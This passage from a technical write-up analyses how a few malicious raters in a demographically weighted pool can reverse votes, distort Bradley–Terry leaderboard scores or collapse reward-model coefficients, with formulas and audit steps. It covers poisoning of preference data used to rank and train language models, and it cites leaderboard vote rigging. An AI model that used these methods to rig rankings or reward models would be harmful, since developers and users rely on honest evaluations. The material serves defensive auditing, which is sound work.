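| Weighting | Weight ratio | Shift the share by 0.02 | Reverse 52–48 by switching votes | Reverse 52–48 by joining the pool |
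|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| Population shares | 5.4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Equal voice | 49 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column covers new raters who claim to belong to the targeted stratum and vote for B. It assumes that the 20 honest members split evenly and the analyst recomputes the weights. Counts are similar in real polls. According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), adding as few as 10 to 52 fake responses would have flipped seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

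The counts for switching hold only if every malicious rater would honestly have voted for A. A malicious rater who prefers B anyway changes nothing by voting for B. An adversary who knows everyone's views can recruit only A's supporters, but one who doesn't will probably also recruit some raters who already prefer B. If 10 of the 20 raters in the targeted stratum support A and he recruits in random order, he needs between nine and ten recruits on average to find five of A's supporters, and 15 in the worst case.

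The table also holds the result at 52–48 as the weights change, but with real data, changing the weights changes the result whenever the strata disagree. Suppose 45% of the targeted stratum and 53% of everyone else prefer A. A's share is 52.8% without weights, 52.2% under population shares, and 49% under equal voice, so B leads under equal voice without any sabotage. An auditor should recalculate the margin for each weighting before comparing reversal counts.

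### Three or more options

With two options, the heaviest of A's supporters are always the best ones to corrupt. This can fail when there are more options and each rater votes for one. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with six voters and three candidates. Candidate *a* has two supporters of weight 3, *b* has four lighter supporters with a total weight of 7, and *c* has none. If a briber who wants *c* to win buys the two heaviest voters, *c* gets 6 votes but *b* still has 7. If he instead buys one voter of weight 3 from *a* and one of weight 2 from *b*, he moves less weight to *c* but also lowers *b*'s total, so *b* and *c* tie for first with 5 each.

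*How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* informally describes the repair, in which the briber chooses a target number of votes, buys the supporters with the most weight from the candidates above that target, and then buys the remaining voters with the most weight until his candidate reaches it. When only first choices count, a refined version of this approach finds the best bribe quickly.

Other voting rules are harder. Faliszewski and colleagues report that weighted bribery is NP-complete when voters rank at least three candidates and the points for second and last place differ, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. It is also NP-complete with two candidates if voters differ in both price and weight. A post-stratified pool is usually easier than these results suggest, because all raters in a stratum have the same weight. With two strata and two options, the auditor can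 try each number of recruits from the targeted stratum, from 0 to 20, and take the rest from the other stratum, choosing the cheapest of A's supporters first in both.

### Two ways to raise the weight ratio

In the standing example, the weight ratio rises from 5.4 to 49 because the designer gives the targeted stratum half of the weight instead of a tenth. The ratio can also rise because fewer people from the stratum join the pool. Let the stratum have $m$ raters and a share $P$ of the weight. Each rater then has a weight of $P/m$, and the shift count becomes

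$$K_{\text{shift}} = \left\lceil \frac{\eta\, m}{P} \right\rceil$$

as long as A has enough supporters in the stratum. Halving $m$ and doubling $P$ both double the weight of each rater. They differ in how much weight the stratum has in total, as the table shows for a pool of 1,000:

| Raters in the stratum | Stratum's share of the weight | Weight ratio | Weight per rater | Shift by 0.02 | Reverse 52–48 |
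|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5.4 | 0.5% | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 10% | 11 | 1% | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 10% | 22 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10% | 55 | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 111 | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 25% | 16 | 1.25% | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 49 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 90% | 441 | 4.5% | 1 | 1 |

If the share $P$ is fixed and the number of upweighted raters falls, eventually a single rater carries the whole share. The weight ratio is then $P(n-1)/(1-P)$, which is 111 here and grows with the size of the pool, but this rater can move the vote by at most 0.10.

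When the number of raters in the stratum is fixed and the stratum's share grows, the weight of each rater in it approaches $1/m$, or 5% with 20 raters. The weight ratio goes to infinity because the 980 raters outside the stratum lose all their weight. In the limit, the estimate is the plain average of the 20 raters in the stratum.

Pools with the same weight ratio can therefore carry quite different risks. The ratio is about 55 both when two raters share 10% of the weight and when 20 raters share 53%. In the first pool, one malicious rater can move the vote by 0.05, and both together by 0.10. In the second, one can move it by less than 0.03, but all 20 together can move it by 0.53. An auditor should prefer the second pool if worried about a lone saboteur and the first if worried about an organised group.

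Narrow strata often cause the first kind of growth. According to Techdirt's *How One Young Black Man Supporting Trump Massively Skews The LA Times* (2016), the University of Southern California pollsters weighted on categories as small as men aged 18 to 21, who made up about 3.3% of adult citizens. They also weighted on several characteristics at once, and the 19-year-old Trump supporter belonged to more than one group that was short of panellists. Capping the weights would have limited his influence but made the poll less representative of those groups.

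However large the ratio grows, replacing raters within one stratum cannot corrupt more than that stratum's share of the weight, $P$. An auditor can therefore quickly check whether a lead is safe from one stratum. Let $p$ be A's overall share of the vote and $a$ its share within the targeted stratum. If everyone in the stratum votes for B, A's overall share falls to $p - Pa$, and A still wins if this is above one half. When half of the stratum supports A, a lead is safe if it is above 55–45 under population shares or above 75–25 under equal voice.

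For a larger lead, the adversary also has to recruit raters outside the targeted stratum. Suppose A leads 58–42 under population shares and 10 of the stratum's 20 raters support A. Switching those 10 lowers A's share by 0.05, to 0.53. Pushing it below 0.50 takes another 33 raters from outside the stratum, for a total of 43. Reversing the same lead in an unweighted pool would take 81.

### Effective sample size

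Analysts who weight a sample often check the cost with Kish's effective sample size. PracTools' *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, the guide to a statistical software package, describes Kish's formula of 1965 as the most common one for the effect of weighting on variance. Healthcare Economist, a blog, writes the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

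and explains it as the size of an equal-probability sample that would be about as precise. The numerator is 1 when the weights sum to 1. If the raters vote independently and their votes all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weighted share is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

The effective sample size in the standing example is 754 under population shares and 78 under equal voice. Weighting by population shares reduces the effective sample size by a quarter and raises the standard error of A's share, a measure of its typical random error, only from 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points. But it lowers the shift count for 0.02 by four fifths, from 20 to 4.

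The two measures differ because honest errors partly cancel and coordinated votes don't. Take four honest raters in the targeted stratum who are each equally likely to vote for A or B. Their votes add a random error of typically 0.5 percentage points to the result. Four malicious raters who all switch from A to B move it by 2 points. The effective sample size also sums over the whole pool, so a few heavy raters can disappear among many light ones. These three pools of 1,000 raters all have an effective sample size of 754:

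| Distribution of the weights | Heaviest rater | Fewest raters who can shift the share by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters at 0.157% each, half at 0.043% | 0.157% | 13 |
| Standing example, population shares | 0.5% | 4 |
| One rater at 1.9%, the others equal | 1.9% | 2 |

In a more extreme case, a stratum makes up 1% of the population and has one rater in a pool of 1,000. The effective sample size is 925, which few analysts would worry about, but anyone who controls that one rater determines the stratum's estimated preference.

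Effective sample size gives a lower bound on the number of raters needed. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $k$ raters can carry at most $\sqrt{k/n_{\text{eff}}}$ of the total weight, so corrupting a fraction $c$ of the weight takes at least $c^2 n_{\text{eff}}$ raters. This bound is usually too low to be useful. With an effective sample size of 754, the bound for a tenth of the weight is 8 raters, but the true count is 20. For 0.02 of the weight, the bound is 0.3 raters, which is uninformative because any attack needs at least one.

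The formula has limits even as a measure of variance. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* points out that Kish derived it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency. In a survey of businesses, where some industries vary much more than others, unequal weights can make the estimate more precise.

Precision still matters for reversal counts, because a developer may refuse to act on a lead that could be due to chance. A 52–48 lead is only 1.3 standard errors from a tie without weights, 1.1 under population shares and 0.35 under equal voice. None of these would pass the usual 5% significance test, which requires about 1.96. If the developer acts only on leads that pass, reversing one that barely passes takes 31 malicious raters without weights, 8 under population shares and 5 under equal voice. The last two counts are close because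 equal voice, the less precise weighting, needs a lead of about 61–39 to pass, and a larger lead takes more switches to overturn.

The adversary can also target such a test, since he may only need to change its result. Ke and Avella Medina count how many observations he would have to change in a trial of calcium and blood pressure with 21 men. The original data showed no significant effect, but changing one observation could make the effect significant at the 5% level. Changing one observation was not enough at the much stricter 0.1% level.

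## How corrupted raters move a weighted Bradley–Terry fit

Four malicious raters in the targeted stratum can lower A's share of the vote by two percentage points, whether A started at 52% or at 95%. Leaderboards often publish Bradley–Terry scores instead of vote shares, and the same two points move those scores by very different amounts. With more than two options, the damage also reaches options that the malicious raters never judged. All of this is easiest to work out for a fixed list in which every option has its own score, as on a leaderboard. (A reward model computes scores from features that many answers share, so influence travels differently there.)

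### Two options

To fit the weighted model, the analyst multiplies the log-probability of each rater's pick by the rater's weight and looks for the scores that make the total as large as possible. Let $p$ be A's weighted share of the vote and $\Delta = s_A - s_B$ the score gap. The weights sum to 1, so the total is

$$\ell(\Delta) = p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

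Its slope is $p - \sigma(\Delta)$, which reaches zero when the model's probability that A wins equals A's share of the vote. The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the share:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta}{dp} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

A small change in A's share $p$ of the vote moves the gap by that change divided by $p(1-p)$. The multiplier is 4 when the vote is even and about 21 when A has 95%.

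At 52–48, the four switches lower A's share to 50% and the gap from 0.08 to 0. At 95–5, they lower the share to 93% and the gap from 2.94 to 2.59, a fall more than four times as large. The derivative at 95% predicts a fall of 0.42, about a sixth too much, because the multiplier shrinks as the share moves towards the middle. If the raters pushed A up from 95% to 97% instead, the gap would grow by 0.53, and 0.42 would be too small an estimate.

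Which contest is more fragile depends on whether the auditor defines failure as a given drop in the gap or a reversal of the order. Lowering the gap by 0.2 takes ten raters from the targeted stratum in a 52–48 contest but three in a 95–5 contest. Reversing the order takes five raters at 52–48 and about 400 at 95–5, even if the adversary starts with the whole targeted stratum. Close contests take so few raters to reverse, which is presumably why attacks on rankings often focus on pairs whose vote share is close to one half, as Goibert and colleagues observe.

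The larger movement in the scores at 95–5 can be harmless, because the predicted rate at which A beats B falls by two percentage points in both contests. The extra movement matters only to someone who uses the scores themselves, for instance by averaging them or training a language model to raise them.

### Scores that run off to infinity

If A wins every comparison, its log-odds have no finite estimate. The same can happen in a longer list even when every option has lost at least once. Suppose a leaderboard holds three new models and 25 old ones, and the new models sometimes beat one another but never lose to an old one. Moving the new models further above the old ones always improves the fit.

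The scores are finite if and only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Ford proved this general condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) give it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses it using a graph with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. Ford's condition holds when the arrows lead from any option to any other, either directly or through other options.

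Whether a finite estimate exists doesn't depend on the size of the weights, as long as they are positive. Suppose group S won every comparison with group T. Adding a constant to every score in S leaves the predictions within each group unchanged and makes every win of S over T more probable, so the fit keeps improving as the constant grows. A single win for T stops this, because its log-probability falls without limit as the groups move apart, even when multiplied by a small positive weight. *ChoiceRank* (2016) proves a matching theorem for a related model of traffic through a network, in which whether an estimate exists depends only on which counts are positive.

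What the weights do affect is how large the finite scores are. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 raters in the standing example prefer A, and one prefers B. The fitted gap depends on who the dissenter is:

| Weighting | Dissenter outside the targeted stratum | Dissenter inside it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Population shares | 6.99 | 5.29 |
| Equal voice | 7.58 | 3.66 |
| Dissenter's weight set to zero | infinite | infinite |

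Dividing a positive weight by ten raises the gap by only about 2.3, so the gap grows slowly until the weight reaches zero, which deletes the rater's votes.

Sana and colleagues make a pool of raters representative in two ways, and both can give raters zero weight. One draws a panel by lottery to match the population. The panel has 145 of the 1,394 raters and 5,737 of the 57,750 comparisons, so about nine raters in ten get zero weight. The other weights every rater in the pool by their chance of being drawn, which drops the comparisons of any rater whose chance is zero. Ford's condition doesn't apply to their results, because they train language models rather than fit a list of scores. But an analyst who thinned out a leaderboard's raters this way, or removed a rater on suspicion of sabotage, could easily delete the only win that kept another model's score from growing without bound.

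According to Butler and Whelan, if a chain of wins leads from one option to another but none leads back, the fitted probability that the first beats the second is 1. If no chain leads either way, the probability is arbitrary, because the data offer no basis for comparing the two. Fitting software may not clearly signal the problem. It improves the scores step by step, and when some of them have no finite value, it usually runs until it reaches its step limit, so the size of those reported scores may depend on that limit.

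To check for the problem, the analyst draws the arrows and computes which options can be reached from which. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of options, so 28 models take only about 22,000 elementary steps. According to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021), the condition for finite scores can be checked only once the outcomes are known, and linking all the options through comparisons does not guarantee it. An auditor should therefore repeat the check after every deletion. Fang and colleagues list a ridge penalty (a charge for large scores) and a Bayesian prior as remedies that keep the scores finite whatever the outcomes. The penalty or prior then determines how far ahead an unbeaten option ends up.

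Ford's condition also gives the Bradley–Terry model a breakdown point in the classical sense. An adversary who replaces votes can send a score to infinity only by splitting the options into two groups and controlling every rater who recorded a win for one group over the other. If the weakest model on a leaderboard has only two wins, each from a different rater, controlling those two raters is enough. Upweighting the targeted stratum doesn't change how many raters the adversary needs, because the condition doesn't depend on their weights.

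### How a change between A and B reaches C

With three or more options, the analyst has to find all the scores together. Butler and Whelan cite a result of Fienberg's that, at the fitted scores, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With weighted raters, both numbers are sums of weights.

In this example, three copies of the standing pool, each with 1,000 raters, compare options A, B and C. One pool judges A against B, another judges A against C, and the third judges C against B. The three pools count equally. When strata are weighted by population share, each of the 20 raters in the targeted stratum has 0.5% of the weight in their own pool. Honest raters prefer A to B by 52–48, A to C by 51–49, and C to B by 51–49. The malicious raters are all in the A–B pool, so they never judge C.

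| Malicious raters | A's share against B | Score of A | Score of C | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0.040 | 0 | −0.040 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.013 | 0 | −0.013 |
| 7 | 48.5% | −0.007 | 0 | 0.007 |

Before the attack, A's wins add up to 0.52 + 0.51 = 1.03, counting each pool as 1. Four switched votes cut the total to 1.01. The old scores still predict 1.03, so A's score has to fall. That also lowers A's predicted win rate against C, but raters in the A–C pool still prefer A by 51–49, which limits the fall. The fit settles where A's predicted total is 1.01, with its predicted win rate slightly above the observed rate against B and slightly below it against C.

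A's lead over B therefore shrinks from 0.08 to 0.027. With only two options, it would have vanished. A's lead over C shrinks from 0.04 to 0.013, even though nobody changed a vote about C. C's score stays at 0 because its wins haven't changed and the changes in A's and B's scores cancel out.

The sixth malicious rater makes all three scores equal, and the seventh reverses the ranking from A, C, B to B, C, A. If A and B were the only options, five malicious raters would be enough to reverse them. The comparisons with C make A slightly harder to overtake, but they also let the attack rank C above A, even though A wins the direct vote between them.

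Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, use a picture of the model that makes such effects easy to calculate. Each option is a junction in an electrical circuit, each pair that raters have compared is a wire, and the scores are voltages. A vote that switches from A to B takes wins away from A and gives them to B, like a current drawn out at A and fed in at B. The conductance of a wire (the ease with which current passes) is the pair's share of the total weight times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability that one of the pair beats the other. If votes with a combined weight of $w$ switch from A to B, then to a first approximation

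$$\text{change in } (s_A - s_B) \approx -\,w\,R_{AB}$$

Here $R_{AB}$ is the effective resistance of the whole circuit between A and B. With two options it equals $1/(p(1-p))$, the multiplier from before. In the three-option example, each pair has a third of the weight, so each wire has a conductance of about 1/12 and resistance of about 12. The direct route from A to B has a resistance of 12 and the detour through C has 24, which in parallel give 8. The four malicious raters carry 0.02/3 of the total weight, and 8 × 0.02/3 is about 0.053, which is how far the gap fell.

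In the circuit, C's voltage must lie between those of A and B. Han and colleagues state the general rule that no two junctions differ in voltage by more than the two where the current enters and leaves. So, to a first approximation, switching votes between A and B changes no other gap by more than it changes the gap between A and B. If C has many comparisons with B and few with A, C moves with B, and C's gap to A changes almost as much as B's does.

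### A leaderboard of 28 models

Adding options creates more indirect paths between any two of them, which lowers the effective resistance. On a leaderboard of 28 evenly matched models with equal weight on all 378 pairs, the effective resistance between any two models is 108. The direct wire alone would have a resistance of 1,512, so the other 26 models make the gap between A and B fourteen times harder to move.

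In the attack described earlier, four raters from the targeted stratum spend all 40 of their comparisons on A against B and so hold 88% of the weight on that pair. If honest raters consider all the models equal, fitting that pair alone would give B a lead of 2.8 and a predicted win rate of 94% against A. The full fit reduces the lead to 0.73 and the win rate to 67%, which is still a large effect for an attack by 0.4% of the raters.

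An adversary who cannot get A and B in the same comparison can still reduce A's lead over B by voting against A in other comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) argues informally that a vote between two models also changes the score of a third, provided enough earlier votes link them. On the even leaderboard, switching a vote from A to a third model lowers A's lead over B half as much as switching a vote from A to B. Each model appears in 27 pairs, so a malicious rater who gets random assignments will see A much more often than A and B together.

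In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes an analyst would have to delete from a leaderboard to change its top model. Trying every subset is impossible, so they calculated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the model to check. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous language models, deleting two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. In both votes, the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, so neither vote involved the model in first place.

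Upsets have this much influence because the effect of adding or deleting a vote depends on how unlikely its result was under the Bradley–Terry fit. If the fit gives model A a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent, a recorded loss puts A 0.95 of a vote below its expected wins, while a loss to an equal opponent puts it only 0.5 below. A malicious rater who adds a vote therefore does nearly twice as much damage by reporting that A lost to the weak opponent as by reporting that it lost to the equal one. Switching an existing vote changes A's wins by one full vote, whoever the opponent is.

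Huang and colleagues found that rankings tended to be more sensitive when the gaps between scores were small. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the sensitivity. Random deletion was far less harmful. The top model on Chatbot Arena kept its place in 77 of 100 trials that each removed 1% of all votes at random. MT-bench, where expert raters judge answers to 80 carefully written questions, was the most robust of the language-model leaderboards they tested. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. All these counts are for votes without demographic weights. They may also be too high, because the search can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

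An auditor can adapt the method to a weighted pool by multiplying each vote's influence by its weight and summing the results for each rater. Sorting raters by that total, instead of by weight alone, shows who could distort a particular gap the most. The auditor still has to refit the model to confirm the result.

Demographic weights can be applied after the fit instead of during it. Petrova and colleagues do this with census shares, after fitting a general score for each language model plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. Applying the shares late doesn't by itself protect against malicious raters. If a group's adjustment came only from its own 20 raters, each would control a twentieth of it, and a census share of 10% would turn that into 0.5% of the result, the same as under direct weighting. Partial pooling provides the protection by pulling a group's adjustments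 towards zero unless the data support them. This probably reduces the effect of a few malicious raters in a small group, but it also reduces the effect of a few honest raters with unusual views.

### Pairs that few raters have judged

A rater with half a percent of the total weight can hold most of the weight on a particular pair. Suppose three raters have judged a pair, one of them belongs to the targeted stratum, and all three have made the same number of comparisons overall. Under population shares, where the weight ratio is 5.4, the rater from the targeted stratum holds 5.4/(5.4 + 2), or 73%, of the weight on the pair. Under equal voice, that rater holds 96%. One rater from the targeted stratum outweighs any number of outsiders smaller than the weight ratio, up to five under population shares and 48 under equal voice.

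Census weights fix the stratum's share of the whole data set and leave its share of each pair to chance. On the 28-model leaderboard with randomly assigned pairs, an average of only 0.53 of the 26 or so comparisons on each pair come from the targeted stratum:

| Comparisons from the targeted stratum | Share of all pairs | Stratum's weight on the pair, population shares | Stratum's weight on the pair, equal voice |
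|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 17% | 65% |
| 2 or more | 10% | 30% or more | 79% or more |

Most pairs have no rater from the stratum, and nearly a third have only one. Real leaderboards can be more uneven. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm that picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, which probably leaves few comparisons between strong and weak models. Even if they had spread the comparisons evenly, each of their 22 strata would have supplied only five to seven per pair.

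In training data for language models, each pair may typically have only one rater. Sana and colleagues use data from conversations in which each rater wrote the prompts and scored the answers, so a single person holds all the weight on each comparison. Fitting a separate score for each answer would not be useful with such data, and a reward model has to link the comparisons through what the answers have in common.

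Sana and colleagues split each rater's weight evenly among that rater's comparisons, so each comparison carries more weight when the rater makes fewer of them. A rater in the targeted stratum who makes ten comparisons puts 0.05% of the total weight on each. One who compares only A with B puts the full 0.5% on that comparison, which is about two thirds of all the weight on the pair. An auditor who compares raters only by their total weight will miss this difference.

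Finding the exposed pairs takes one pass through the data:

1. Give each comparison its own weight, $w_r/N_r$, where $w_r$ is the rater's weight and $N_r$ is the number of comparisons that rater made.
2. For each pair of options, add up the weights of all its comparisons.
3. For each rater who judged the pair, divide the weight of that rater's comparisons on it by the pair's total.
4. List the pairs on which one rater holds more than half of the weight, then those on which a few raters from the same stratum do.

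A large share of a pair is only a warning sign, because the pair itself may hardly matter. What counts is how much the fit relies on it, which the auditor can measure by multiplying the conductance of the pair's wire by the effective resistance between its ends. This product, the pair's leverage, lies between 0 and 1. If a rater holds a share $h$ of the weight on a pair and switches all of it, the gap moves by roughly

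$$\frac{h \times \text{leverage}}{p(1-p)}$$

Leverage is 1 when a pair is the only link between two parts of the leaderboard, and the formula then reduces to the one for two options. On the even leaderboard of 28 models, every pair has leverage 1/14. A pair with only three comparisons on an otherwise well-compared leaderboard has even less. A rater from the targeted stratum might hold 73% of the weight on such a pair, but switching that rater's vote would move the gap by less than 0.06.

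The dangerous case is a new model that has been compared with only one other model, A. Suppose three raters have compared the two, one of them from the targeted stratum. That rater and one other prefer the new model, and the third prefers A. With raters weighted by population shares, the new model enters the leaderboard 1.86 points above A. If the rater from the targeted stratum switches, it enters 1.86 below, and its gap to every other model also shifts by about 3.7 points. Without demographic weights, the same switch would have moved it from 0.69 above A to 0.69 below. If the other two raters had both preferred A, the switch would have left the new model with no wins and therefore no finite score.

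## Measuring influence in a feature-based reward model

Unlike a leaderboard, which gives each language model its own score, a reward model computes its scores from features that many answers share. A rater who keeps rejecting answers that cite sources can therefore lower the reward for citing sources, even in answers to prompts on other subjects.

### From features to scores

The simplest model of this kind represents each answer as a list of numbers $\phi$, called features, multiplies each by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose the features are length in hundreds of words, with a coefficient of 0.1, and the number of sources cited, with a coefficient of 0.5. Answer A has 300 words and two sources, so its reward is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3. Answer B has 500 words and no sources, so its reward is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of being preferred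 to B. In a neural reward model, the features are typically several thousand unnamed numbers that the network computes from the prompt and the answer, but the last step is usually the same kind of weighted sum.

The gap depends only on the difference $z$ between the two answers' features. In the example, $z$ is −2 for length and 2 for sources. On a leaderboard, $z$ has a 1 for one model, a −1 for its opponent and a 0 for every other model. Huang and colleagues use this encoding to rewrite the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression.

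To fit the coefficients $\theta$ to a weighted pool, let rater $r$ have weight $w_r$ and make $N_r$ comparisons. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the rater picked the first answer in comparison $i$, and −1 if the rater picked the second. The analyst looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$F(\theta) = \sum_r w_r\,\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i \in r}\log\!\big(1+e^{-t_i\,\theta\cdot z_i}\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

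The logistic loss inside the sum is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer that the rater picked. The last term is a ridge penalty, which increases with the size of the coefficients, and the ridge strength $\lambda$ controls how heavily they are penalized. Neural network developers often use a similar penalty called weight decay.

### The effect of one switched label

Write $c_i = w_r/N_r$ for the weight of a single comparison. Switching its label reverses the sign of $t_i$. Since $\log(1+e^{u}) - \log(1+e^{-u}) = u$, the switch adds exactly $c_i t_i\,\theta\cdot z_i$ to the objective. The old coefficients were at the bottom of a bowl, and the added term tilts the bowl by $c_i t_i z_i$. Dividing the tilt by the curvature of the bowl gives the distance to the new bottom, to a first approximation:

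$$\Delta\theta \approx -\,t_i\,c_i\,H^{-1}z_i, \qquad H = \sum_j c_j\,p_j(1-p_j)\,z_j z_j^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Here $p_j$ is the fitted probability that the first answer wins comparison $j$. The weighted Hessian $H$ is a matrix with one row and one column per feature, and it measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction.

A switched label therefore does more damage when the comparison carries more weight, when its two answers differ more, and when the other comparisons provide little information about the same features. Demographic weights raise $c_i$ for a rater in the targeted stratum, but they also raise the curvature contributed by the stratum's other raters.

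The auditor usually cares about the gap between two answers, not the coefficients. If the answers' features differ by $v$, the gap changes by about $-t_i c_i\,v^{\top}H^{-1}z_i$. On a leaderboard without a ridge, this reduces to the circuit formula, and $z^{\top}H^{-1}z$ is the effective resistance between the two models.

Removing a comparison does less than switching it. If $q_i$ is the fitted probability of the label that the rater gave, removal changes the coefficients by

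$$\Delta\theta \approx -\,t_i\,c_i\,(1-q_i)\,H^{-1}z_i$$

The extra factor, $1-q_i$, is the size of the residual (the gap between the label and the prediction). It is largest for upsets, which is why upsets mattered so much on Chatbot Arena.

### Bounded labels, unbounded features

Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, identifies wrong labels and extreme features as two ways contaminated data can distort a logistic regression. A wrong label alone has limited effect because the residual never exceeds 1. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* makes the same point about misclassified responses, which can only be 0 or 1.

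A feature difference has no such ceiling unless the analyst imposes one. If one answer is 5,000 words longer than the other, the difference in the length feature is 50 instead of the usual 2 or 3. The danger depends on the label. Suppose a single feature has a coefficient of 1 and a difference of 10. If the rater's label agrees with the model, the residual is about 0.00005, and the comparison has almost no influence. If the label disagrees, the residual is nearly 1, and the influence is about ten times that of an equally surprising label on a pair with a difference of 1. Statisticians call the first case a good leverage point and the second a bad leverage point.

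The counterpart here of the leverage score for pairs on a leaderboard is $c_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i^{\top}H^{-1}z_i$. It stays below 1 however extreme the features are, because a comparison with a huge feature difference also adds curvature. When the score is close to 1, the simple removal formula gives far too low an estimate, because it includes curvature that disappears when the comparison is removed. Dividing the estimate by 1 minus the score corrects for this. Huang and colleagues offer this kind of correction as a slightly slower alternative.

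### Coefficients that collapse to zero

*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves that bad leverage points added to a logistic regression without a penalty can make the slopes collapse to zero, but can't send them to infinity. Although the influence of such points is unbounded, the estimate stays within a fixed limit for any given number of added points, provided the honest data have a finite estimate. In ordinary linear regression, a single outlier can send the coefficients to infinity.

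Two added points per feature are enough to force the coefficients close to zero. In the proof, both points have the same extreme value of the feature but opposite labels. Any coefficient noticeably above or below zero then makes one label almost certain, which is badly wrong for the point with the other label. The loss on that point can exceed the loss on all the honest data, so a coefficient near zero minimizes the total loss. With $d$ features and $n$ honest observations, the breakdown point is therefore at most $2d/(n+2d)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

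Positive rater weights don't change this count. Halving an outlier's weight halves its loss, but the adversary can make up for that with a more extreme feature. As with infinite scores on a leaderboard, the classical breakdown point doesn't reflect the effect of demographic weights.

According to Croux and colleagues, Christmann showed in 1994 that replacing enough observations sends every sensible estimator to infinity, and that the number needed is the same for all of them. It equals the number of observations in "overlap", roughly those that prevent the features from separating the two labels perfectly. Because that number can't help in choosing between estimators, Croux and colleagues count added points instead and treat a collapse to zero as breakdown.

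A collapsed reward model gives every answer the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A language model trained on it would learn nothing about what raters want. A partial collapse, in which the coefficient of one feature falls to zero while the others still work, is probably the more realistic danger. The reward model would then look normal but give no weight to, say, whether an answer respects a religious custom.

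Croux and colleagues note that when the estimates go to infinity, their standard errors do too, which warns the analyst. A collapse to zero is harder to detect because it gives no such warning. Classification accuracy is a better indicator. In a medical data set of 39 observations, adding one bad leverage point brought the share of correctly classified cases close to 50%, no better than guessing. An auditor of a weighted pool should calculate accuracy separately for each stratum. If the model's accuracy falls from 75% to 50% on the 20 raters in the targeted stratum and doesn't change elsewhere, accuracy over all 1,000 raters falls by only half a percentage point.

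Croux and colleagues also test the simple remedy of giving zero weight to observations with extreme features. In simulations with 100 honest observations and 11 bad leverage points, it nearly eliminated the large bias in the usual estimates. The remedy is less attractive when the raters represent a population. If a small group asks about unusual subjects or writes in an unusual dialect, its honest comparisons may also have extreme features, and the remedy would discard the data that the demographic weights are meant to amplify.

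A rater who only labels assigned pairs can create a bad leverage point only when assigned a pair with extreme features, while a rater who also writes the prompts can try to produce such a pair.

### A limit on one rater's effect

The ridge penalty and a limit on the size of the features together give a guarantee that doesn't rely on a first-order approximation. Let $D$ be the largest Euclidean length of any feature difference. If one rater of weight $w$ switches any number of labels, the objective gains a linear term whose slope is at most $wD$, because the slope is $w$ times an average over the rater's comparisons, each of which contributes at most $D$.

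The ridge makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\lambda$ in every direction. Moving a distance $s$ away from the old minimum therefore raises the slope by at least $\lambda s$. At the new minimum, the old objective's slope must cancel the added one, so $\lambda s$ cannot be larger than $wD$:

$$\|\theta' - \theta\| \le \frac{wD}{\lambda}$$

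If the rater can also replace the pairs, the adversary removes one set of losses and adds another. Each set has a slope of at most $wD$, so the limit on movement doubles to $2wD/\lambda$, provided the new pairs also stay within $D$. For several malicious raters, the auditor replaces $w$ with their corrupted weight. The heaviest-first rule then gives a lower bound on the number of raters needed to cause a given movement, though the true number may be much larger.

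*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani et al., 2023) proves a similar result for models in which each option has its own score. It uses a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, equivalent to a ridge of strength $1/\tau^2$. Adding, deleting or changing one win-or-loss comparison can move the whole list of scores by at most $4\sqrt{2}\,\tau^2$. This bound grows to infinity as the prior widens, and there is no bound if people can report a margin of victory of any size. Tournesol, a website where people compare videos, uses a model from this family. The guarantee is useful there even without sabotage, because misclicks are common online.

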